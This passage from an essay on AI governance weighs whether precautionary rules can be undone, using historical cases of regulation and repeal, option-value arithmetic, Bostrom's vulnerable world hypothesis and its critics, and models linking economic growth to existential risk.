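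- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups made up only of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance.

These remedies still need people who think for themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says that developers can protect their training data by keeping old human writing, but that this won't restore the independence of people whose habits AI has already shaped. It calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown".

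Values can also be uniform without being stable. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson now worries that the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it used to, and that these are changing faster than ever, often for the worse. If everyone thought alike, people could still change their minds every decade, though they would have fewer alternatives to compare.

The unplanned narrowing would matter most if it came shortly before a deliberate lock-in. The first people able to design their successors' values, or to write a treaty that machines enforce indefinitely, would have to choose from the ideas they knew. If they had all spent years taking advice from similar AI systems, they might agree easily and think their agreement showed they were right.

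## Is regulation easier to undo than catastrophe?

The argument for restraint needs more than the fact that a legislature can repeal a law but nobody can reverse extinction. A rule that people could repeal but never do would have much the same effect as one they couldn't. The argument therefore also depends on how often people undo rules, how long they take, and whether they recover what they lost because of the rules.

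### Rules that people relaxed

Biologists once restricted their own research and then loosened the restrictions within a few years. By the early 1970s they could use recombinant DNA techniques to join genes from different species, but nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could escape and make people ill. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones. Scientists partly lifted the ban at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, ending the full halt after about seven months.

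In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that let most recombinant DNA research continue under various degrees of containment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines could be amended as researchers gained experience, and within a few years that experience showed the dangers to be minimal. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes how the rules were then relaxed. About 80% of studies used one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1980, many scientists using it no longer had to send NIH the details and only had to notify a local review board, and that November NIH lowered the requirements for physical containment. In July 1981, NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt research with the strain, so most of the field had gone from a moratorium to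 very light supervision in seven years.

Relaxing the guidelines went smoothly partly because they let people keep experimenting, which produced the evidence for relaxing them. The scientists whose work was restricted had asked for the restrictions themselves and had no wish to prolong them. There was also more than one set of rules to compare. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that in 1976 a European advisory committee, after a detailed comparison, left each country to choose between the American guidelines and the British ones.

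The committee itself was harder to get rid of than its rules. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, the committee's work was winding down in 1982 when a report on gene splicing suggested that it might review the transfer of DNA into humans. The committee took on that role, and NIH did not end it until 2019.

US airline deregulation took much longer but went further. From 1938, federal officials decided which airlines could fly between cities in different states and what they could charge. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which held these powers for most of that time, let no new major airline into the market in forty years. Its authority did not cover flights within a single state, so Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas could set their own fares. They charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines over similar distances. Senate hearings in 1975 drew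 attention to the difference. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that airline deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, in 1977 prices. Repeal ended the loss, but travellers who had overpaid since 1938 got no refund. Congress also kept the safety rules for aircraft, so it undid one kind of regulation without giving up another.

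The European Union postponed some of its AI rules before they took effect. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late, countries had not set up the authorities that would check compliance, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

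The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament adopted it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it took effect, only six days before the old deadline. Eight months is fast for 27 countries. But the change only delayed the duties, and the same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The delay was probably also easier to pass because few businesses had come to depend on the duties yet. It is good evidence that legislators can correct a new rule, but little evidence about whether they can correct one that has been in force for half a century.

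### Rules that lasted

The US has banned civil supersonic flight over land since 1973. Aircraft that fly faster than sound create a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration tested how people would react to eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that residents made more than 5,000 damage claims, and that the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%.

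So the ban had evidence behind it. Its fault, from a dynamist's point of view, was that it limited speed when the harm came from noise. A manufacturer that found a way to fly fast and quietly would still have broken the rule. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom. Even then, the agency foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed special authorisations for testing, but these don't cover ordinary passenger flights.

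The FAA asked for information on supersonic noise in 1986, proposed rules for take-off and landing in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 and restated its policy in 2008, but the ban stayed in place. In June 2025, an executive order directed the agency to repeal it. The FAA now proposes to let aircraft fly at any speed if the boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom added about eighteen times as much, roughly 2 pounds per square foot, based on a figure from Popular Science.

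The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA proposes new framework for supersonic overland flight* (2026), the order requires final noise standards by June 2027. In November 2026, 53 years after the ban began, the repeal was still a proposal. Popular Science points out that the FAA proposed the repeal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new, quieter aircraft. If the booms turn out to be worse than expected, the repeal will itself have to be reversed.

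The harm done by the ban is hard to measure. The FAA estimates that its proposal would save about $2.4 million, but that covers only the paperwork for special authorisations. The main loss, if there was one, is the aircraft that nobody designed because of the ban. There may have been few of them, since Congress had already stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and economists doubted that it would ever pay for itself. Concorde flew mostly over oceans, and no one knows what a second or third generation would have been like if it had been allowed to fly from New York to Los Angeles.

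The same difficulty arises with US nuclear power, where the claimed losses are far larger. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, a well-known opponent of precautionary regulation, calls it the "ultimate example" of too much precaution. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. The number depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules, which nobody can observe. High interest rates, slow growth in electricity demand and bad project management also stopped reactor projects. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

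The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated American reactors since 1975. In May 2025, another executive order demanded a "wholesale revision" of its rules. The results have started to arrive:

- In September 2026, the agency proposed a broad overhaul of how it licenses and oversees reactors, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes.
- In October, the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse safety evidence from reactors that the energy or defence departments had already authorised.
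- In November, it published new rules for contested licence hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls them the most significant changes to its procedures since 2004. They include strict deadlines, with most of the complex cases on an 18-month schedule.

This is a real reversal, though half a century late, and people can reasonably dispute whether it is wise. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* fear that the October rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, though the NRC replies that its safety requirements have not changed. One NRC commissioner told Congress that the staff the agency had lost were its most senior and experienced. Deregulation can therefore be slow to undo as well, because an agency can rewrite a rule in a year but cannot replace thirty years' experience that fast.

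### Crisis powers and expiry dates

Governments might well regulate advanced AI in a hurry after an accident or an attack, and the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that rules made this way are especially likely to stay. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he described a "ratchet effect". A war or depression leads people to demand action, and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of them but still has more power than it would have had without the crisis, and the next crisis starts from that higher level.

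Higgs thought the lasting change was partly in people's beliefs. People get used to the new powers, courts approve them, and officials and businesses come to rely on them. In 1943, for example, the US government began making employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still withhold it today. Governments can also reuse powers in a different kind of emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use against Germany, and in 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks.

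Governments often do give up crisis powers, though. The US government had dropped most wartime rationing and price controls by the end of 1946. Higgs allows for this, since he claims only that governments don't give up all the power they gain. We also can't easily tell a ratchet from steady growth, because we can't observe how large the American state would have become without the two world wars. His account is most convincing about particular powers that we can trace from a crisis to the present. For AI, it is a reason to worry more about sweeping emergency powers than about narrow technical rules, and a worldwide surveillance system would be far harder to dismantle than an airline board.

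The obvious remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the law's opponents to its supporters.

An expiry date is sometimes enough to end a law. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But legislators often renew nearly all the provisions that are due to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, one of which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until they lapsed in March 2020.

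American states tried the idea on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close its regulatory agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other states adopted some version within about five years. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviewing agencies took a lot of time, and legislators seldom closed an important one.

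An expiry date makes legislators look at a rule again and raises the chance of repeal, but does not reliably lead to it. It can also end a protection that hardly anyone opposes. A US law that helped companies share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. If a rule were preventing an AI takeover, a six-week lapse might matter a great deal.

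### What it is worth to wait

People who disagree about AI policy often agree that it is good to keep options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that somebody could develop now or later, when development is irreversible and we may learn in the meantime how much the land is worth in its natural state. They found that even someone indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to develop the land than a simple comparison of average benefits suggests. Economists now usually call the extra value of waiting "option value", or more precisely, "quasi-option value".

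Suppose a dam would bring 2 units of benefit in its first decade and 18 afterwards. The valley it would flood is equally likely to turn out to be worth 30 or nothing, and we will know which in ten years. Building now gives 20, and promising never to build gives 15 on average. If we wait, we lose the first 2 units, but we can then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build the dam for 18 if it is not. Waiting therefore gives 24 on average, more than either building now or promising never to build.

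Without the new information, the best we could do after ten years would be to build the dam for 18, which is worse than building it at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only when people learn something. The DNA guidelines did well by this standard because research continued under containment. A pause in AI development would do badly if nobody studied how to control AI systems in the meantime.

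Option value can also count against regulation. Winter and Bullock think regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so adopting one too early would close off other options. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now, while spending almost without limit on the information and staff they would need to regulate well later. This is sensible if a clear warning comes before a catastrophe. Otherwise, governments could lose the option to regulate before they use it, and Winter and Bullock themselves warn that a government that waits for unmistakable risks will probably be too late.

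Repealing a rule lets people experiment again, but some of the experiments it prevented are gone for good. An airline that was blocked in 1950 can't get back the years it would have operated. Approving a drug doesn't help the patients who died waiting for it, and if the claims about nuclear power are roughly right, overregulation has already caused deaths on the scale of a major war. Skilled people retire, and a line of research may lose the one group that would have pursued it. Regulation and catastrophe therefore both cause permanent losses, but an existential catastrophe also takes away everything that would have come afterwards.

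### When would a rule pay for itself?

How much experimentation a rule prevents depends on how long it takes to be repealed. As a rough example, a rule that blocks 30% of all experiments and has a 2% chance of repeal each year would last 1/0.02 = 50 years on average. Over that time, it would block 0.3 × 50 = 15 years' worth of experiments.

Suppose the rule lowers the chance of losing an open future by one percentage point, and that this future would otherwise last *H* years. On average, the rule saves 0.01 × *H* years. It is worthwhile only if 0.01 × *H* is more than 15, so *H* must be more than 1,500 years.

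If nobody ever repeals the rule, the loss is 0.3 × *H*, because the rule blocks 30% of experiments for as long as the future lasts. A longer future no longer strengthens the case for the rule, since the loss grows along with the benefit. The rule is then worth adopting only if it cuts the risk by more than 30 percentage points. On most of the estimates of AI risk, even removing the danger completely would cut it by far less than that.

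| Yearly chance of repeal | Average life of the rule | Years' worth of experiment lost | Future needed for a 1-point cut in risk to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 3 | 300 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 15 | 1,500 years |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 150 | 15,000 years |
| Never repealed | As long as the future | 30% of everything | No length is enough |

The argument therefore depends on the rule being reversible, and even a small chance of permanence can defeat it. If the rule has a 1% chance of being permanent, and otherwise has the usual 2% chance of repeal each year, the future has to last about 2,100 years for the rule to do more good than harm. If the chance of permanence is above 3.3%, or one in thirty, no future is long enough, because the chance of losing 30% of everything outweighs the one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

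The historical cases don't show whether the real chance is above or below one in thirty. A rule with a 2% yearly chance of repeal has about a 34% chance of surviving for 53 years, so the supersonic ban is consistent with the example, but it is equally consistent with a much lower figure. These cases are also famous ones, not a random sample of government rules. People who want heavy restraints on AI should be able to explain how those restraints would end. A treaty that machines enforce might have no exit, unlike a voluntary pause, which a company can drop whenever it likes.

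The case for the 2% rule also depends on how long the future would last. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, an open future lasts 1,000 years on average, which is too short to justify the rule. At 0.01%, it lasts 10,000 years, and the rule is easily worthwhile. As in Thorstad's model, greater danger weakens the case for sacrifice unless the danger is temporary.

The model gives every experiment equal value, though a rule aimed at the most dangerous 30% might sacrifice little benefit, and one that blocked an invention as valuable as penicillin could sacrifice a great deal. It gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. It leaves out the suffering of people who die in a catastrophe, which would strengthen the case for the rule, and the lives that blocked inventions would have saved, which would weaken it. It also assumes that the rule works and that the chance of repeal stays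 the same every year. In Higgs's account, people get used to a rule, so the chance of repeal would fall as the rule aged.

Its most important assumption is that the protection continues after the rule ends. That could be true if the danger is temporary, for example because researchers use the fifty years to find out how to make AI systems reliably safe. But if the rule only reduces the danger while it is in force, by 0.02 percentage points a year, then each year of the rule loses 0.3 years' worth of experiment and preserves 0.0002 × *H*. The rule is still worthwhile only if the future would last more than 1,500 years, and that threshold is nearly the same whether the rule lasts ten years or a hundred, as long as its duration is short compared with *H*. Easy repeal is then no longer an advantage, because the danger returns on the day the rule ends. A dynamist can comfortably accept a restraint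 that gives people time to solve a problem, but if the danger never goes away, the restraint would have to be permanent.

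## Can protection against catastrophe itself close the future?

If some dangers never go away, people may want permanent protection, which could itself lock in the future. Some critics of AI safety fear that governments would set up a worldwide authority to prevent catastrophe, and that it would never give up its power. Others argue that slowing growth would leave humanity exposed to existing dangers for longer.

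### Bostrom's urn

Much of the dispute about worldwide authority goes back to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

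His main example is a world where people could easily make an atomic bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. A government in that world could try to keep the method secret, but physics students would soon rediscover it, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

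Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 people today. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be lost. Civilisation could survive that, but if each of those people could release a virus that kills billions, stopping all but eight would not be nearly enough.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This has three features:

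- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves the most serious problems between states.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could change people's motives enough to help much. He also rejects a halt to all technological development, because he thinks it would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

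To deal with individuals, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. If this cost about $140 per person a year, he calculates, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its output. To deal with states, he wants a global institution strong enough, for example, to abolish nuclear weapons and prevent anyone from rebuilding them.

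Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first. Watching citizens would not solve that problem, and he thinks it might even make conflict between states worse.

### How far Bostrom goes

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives us a reason to favour more surveillance and stronger global governance. He does not argue that these would be good on balance, and he deliberately says little about their drawbacks. He does mention some that a dynamist would recognise. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way.

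In practice, he would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own machines.

His point about timing supports the opposite conclusion. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate the system. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent groups to agree before the system operates, but he leaves open how well that would work. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. That hope is reasonable given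 the ratchet effect, but it means building the system before anyone knows whether a danger requires it.

He defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from such disasters, but he chose this low threshold because he thought they would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

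Someone who mainly cares about keeping the future open might therefore weigh such protection differently. Suppose a surveillance state lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 15% of humanity by 20 percentage points, but had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It would save about 240 million lives on average, but it would also make the end of an open future more likely, unless the disaster was quite likely to lead to extinction or something equally final.

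### Toner on black and grey balls

Toner says Bostrom's paper is probably her least favourite on existential risk. She isn't sure how far he meant it as a recommendation, but she thinks many people in AI safety share its assumption that only top-down control can deal with sufficiently dangerous technology.

When people ask her what the alternative is, as they often do, she answers that if black balls are real, we are probably doomed. She also thinks people who plan for black balls pay too little attention to the harm their solutions would do in a world without any. Many technologies are probably dark grey, meaning that their danger depends on the society around them. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software is very dangerous if criminals get it while hospitals are still running old programs, but much less so if the hospitals have had six months to fix those programs.

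This is a good reason not to treat every dangerous AI system as a black ball. It applies less to a system that could take control of the world by itself, because society might not get the chance to adapt.

### Thiel on fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe could lead to a worldwide tyranny. He explains this in Christian terms, with Armageddon as the destruction of the world and the Antichrist as a person or system that takes over the world while claiming to save it.

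In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel discussed two early twentieth-century works of fiction in which such a figure comes to rule the world. Neither really explains why people would let him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. In 1750, a promise of "peace and safety" would have won a ruler limited power, but people who fear the end of everything might give up far more.

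He objects to the slogan "one world or none", from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, because it makes world government sound like the only way to survive. He would rather ask people to choose between the Antichrist and Armageddon, since both are obviously bad and people would look for a third option. He also points out that nobody could leave a world state, which he compares to East Germany with no escape. For a similar reason, Caplan thought that the survival of freer countries helps bring tyrannies down.

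Thiel returned to the subject in four lectures in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He accused Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg of arguing for a world government to stop science. He thought parts of such a system already existed in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions.

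That misdescribes Bostrom, who rejects a general halt to technology and wants stronger policing and governance partly so that science can safely continue. Thiel's reason for ranking the dangers is also weak. He told the Hoover Institution that we should worry much more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon, because no one worries about the Antichrist. Neglect is a good reason to examine a danger, but it is little evidence of how likely the danger is. Toner also reports that people in AI safety increasingly count concentrated power among the risks, so the danger is less neglected than it was.

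Thiel's account of how fear works deserves more serious attention, and the nuclear age provides a test. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The plan failed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Frightened governments armed themselves against each other instead of uniting. Thiel could reply that AI makes the world much easier to control than it was in 1946, as its use in repression suggests. But a ruler would still have to get rival governments to submit, and fear of a technology can make them less willing to.

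### Would a global authority make things worse?

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) calls proposals for a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". Three months earlier, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky had gone further, suggesting that governments should be prepared to bomb data centres.

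Thierer expects many countries would never agree to stop developing AI while their adversaries continued. He also thinks attempts to make them agree could block useful research, restrict freedom and create hostility between nations. He prefers constant communication between governments, professional standards, informal agreements and cooperation among small groups of countries. He accepts that stricter rules may be necessary for particular uses, such as widespread automated policing with facial recognition.

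Thierer's two complaints partly conflict. If countries would ignore a global regulator, it could not lock in the future, though an attempt to impose one by force might start a war. He also wants the United States to keep up with its adversaries' capabilities. That is sensible for any one country, but if every country does it, they could end up in the kind of race that worries Bostrom.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, argues more directly that a strong global state would add to the danger. Governments have caused many of the deadliest events in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might strengthen a rival.

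The body responsible for protecting people from dangerous inventions would also want powerful technology for itself, and would end up owning some of the worst of those inventions. Bostrom's surveillance system relies on AI that watches everyone, and he suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state defied the ban and tried to rebuild its own. Even with the power to solve a problem, the body might not use it. Many governments, for example, could tax fossil fuels but subsidise them instead.

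Tabarrok's argument is strong against the full Panopticon but much weaker against limited measures. He accepts that international agreements and monitoring have helped to restrain nuclear weapons. The main dispute is whether limited measures tend to grow into unlimited ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming anything like a world government. But its inspectors need countries' permission to enter, and an agency with its own automated police might not.

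### What governments had actually done by the end of 2026

Governments have mostly responded to AI in ways that fall far short of a world authority:

- **Voluntary accords.** In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. It created no binding duties. The next year, 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks, with no legal penalty if they broke the promise.
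- **National and regional laws.** The EU's AI Act is binding, and the largest fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but not to AI that they only use elsewhere. In 2026, as we saw, the EU postponed some of its main duties.
- **International bodies and treaties.** The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but each country carries it out through its own laws and can leave out national defence. In 2025, the United Nations set up a panel of 40 scientific experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence but can't give orders.

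By December 2026, no international body had the power to shut down a data centre or stop a company from training a model. An American official told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Thiel's prediction had not come true, but this is only weak evidence against it, because he is predicting what people will do when they are frightened enough, and alarm about AI had grown sharply only in 2026.

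A world authority might also be one country's regulator rather than a new UN agency. Thiel has said that American drug and nuclear regulators in effect regulate the whole world, because other countries defer to them. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the American restrictions on exports of advanced computer chips, which began in October 2022 and can bind foreign manufacturers that use American technology. Washington has since relaxed some of them, but they show that one country can affect who builds advanced AI in other countries.

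The main reason for those restrictions was military competition with China, rather than fear of extinction. This suggests that Thiel may be partly right about where the power could come from but too confident about the motive, because a government can justify trying to dominate its rivals without Bostrom's hypothesis.

### Does slower growth prolong the danger?

The other objection would apply even if no government abused its powers. Tabarrok argues that many dangerous inventions have antidotes, as vaccines are for some viruses, and that faster progress improves our chances of finding them in time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If we draw them one at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If we draw five at once, the chance that it comes first or in the same handful is about 72%. But an antidote that arrives at the same time helps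 only if people can use it quickly enough. Scientists might design a vaccine within days, but factories would still need months to make it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a related idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels.

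Suppose technology passes through a stage with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1%, then one with a yearly risk of 0.3%, and then becomes perfectly safe. If each dangerous stage lasts 50 years, humanity has about an 82% chance of reaching safety. If progress is twice as fast, so that each stage lasts 25 years, the chance rises to about 90%. People living through it might think faster progress had made things worse, because the risk would triple after 25 years instead of 50. If progress stopped permanently in the first stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain, because the yearly risk would never fall.

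Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The world might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

If no safe level of technology exists, catastrophe is certain in this model no matter how fast growth is, but faster growth could bring it sooner. A dynamist who would be happy with another thousand open years might therefore still prefer to stop at 0.1%.

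### How richer societies buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that a safe stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption people should give up to reduce the risk. The planner might, for example, fund pandemic detection or ban dangerous production methods.

If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. The model makes three main assumptions about these numbers:

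- α is positive, so better technology raises the risk if people give up nothing more for safety.
- β is greater than α, so the risk would fall if consumption stayed the same and all the gains from new technology went into safety.
- β is also greater than 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk by less than the one before.

People in a poor society badly need more food, medicine and housing, so the planner accepts new risks to provide them. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

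Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 1.5, each doubling adds only about 71% as much as the last. In this model, lasting survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the risk keeps falling, but so slowly that its sum over time still has no limit.

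In their worked example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the yearly risk is now about 0.1%. The risk begins to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival. A sudden jump forward by ten years' worth of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and ten years with no progress would lower it by about the same amount. A ten-year pause that reduced some other existential risk by two percentage points would therefore easily be worth it.

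Under the planner's policy in this example, growth makes the world safer because people accept stricter and stricter limits on how they use technology. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption grows by only 0.8%, so the share of possible consumption that people enjoy halves about every 58 years. The example therefore gives little support to opponents of regulation.

### What the growth argument assumes

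The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but does have to respond sensibly to danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds the general idea that richer societies put more weight on safety consistent with data. But rivalry can lead even a rich society to take reckless risks. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how much they consume.

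The mechanism also depends on people being in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if the values of a transformative AI system are locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising existential risk, people may fail to take the necessary precautions. After an AI takeover, being rich enough to want more safety would not help them.

Another assumption is that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the result can reverse if safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In their example, the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. The total risk is finite if technology grows slowly enough, but if it grows too fast, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain.

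That could easily describe AI. Treaties take years to negotiate, and researchers may need time to understand how a system works. Training new models more often doesn't make governments negotiate any faster. AI systems might help by doing much of the safety research, but then speeding up AI would be safe only if that research kept ahead of the danger.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this work and doubted that existential risk would soon drop to a very low level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer model addresses his criticism. It does offer a reason why risk could fall, but one that depends on all these assumptions.

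### If the new technology is the danger

AI developers might cause a catastrophe by building and releasing new systems, even if systems that people have used safely for years pose hardly any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and their main result does not hold for it in general.

If each new experiment has a fixed risk of disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. Stopping before the dangerous ones would lower it. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes faster growth more likely to help, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

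Most situations probably combine both kinds of risk. Suppose that a set of new inventions normally takes 50 years. Existing dangers add 0.01% of risk a year, and the inventions themselves add 2 percentage points in total at normal speed. If developing them twice as fast doubles their risk, and taking twice as long halves it, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Speed of progress | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from new inventions | Total |
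|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 0.25 points | 4 points | 4.25 points |
| Normal | 0.5 points | 2 points | 2.5 points |
| Half | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points |
| One-tenth | 5 points | 0.2 points | 5.2 points |

In this example, half speed is safest, but slowing to a tenth is riskier than doubling the speed. A passage from the newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), makes the general point that even if haste adds to the danger, the safest rate of growth is above zero so long as existing technology poses any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". That is a good argument against stopping all progress forever, but a positive rate could still be much slower than today's.

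The forecasts from the 2022 tournament allow a rough estimate of the trade-off in temporarily pausing advanced AI. The experts' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were about 6% from all causes and 3% from AI. If the other 3% is spread evenly over eighty years, a ten-year pause would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk, on the generous assumption that advanced AI would remove all the other dangers as soon as it arrived. The pause would lower the total risk if it cut the danger from AI by more than about an eighth, or about a fifth on the superforecasters' figures.

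Subtracting medians this way gives only a rough estimate, and nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the danger. But the figures suggest that the danger of waiting is not large enough by itself to rule out a pause.

The economist Chad Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. According to the newsletter *AI acceleration*, he finds that if people care a lot about risk, even infinite wealth might not be worth the risk of extinction. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because that benefit directly offsets some of the potential loss of life.

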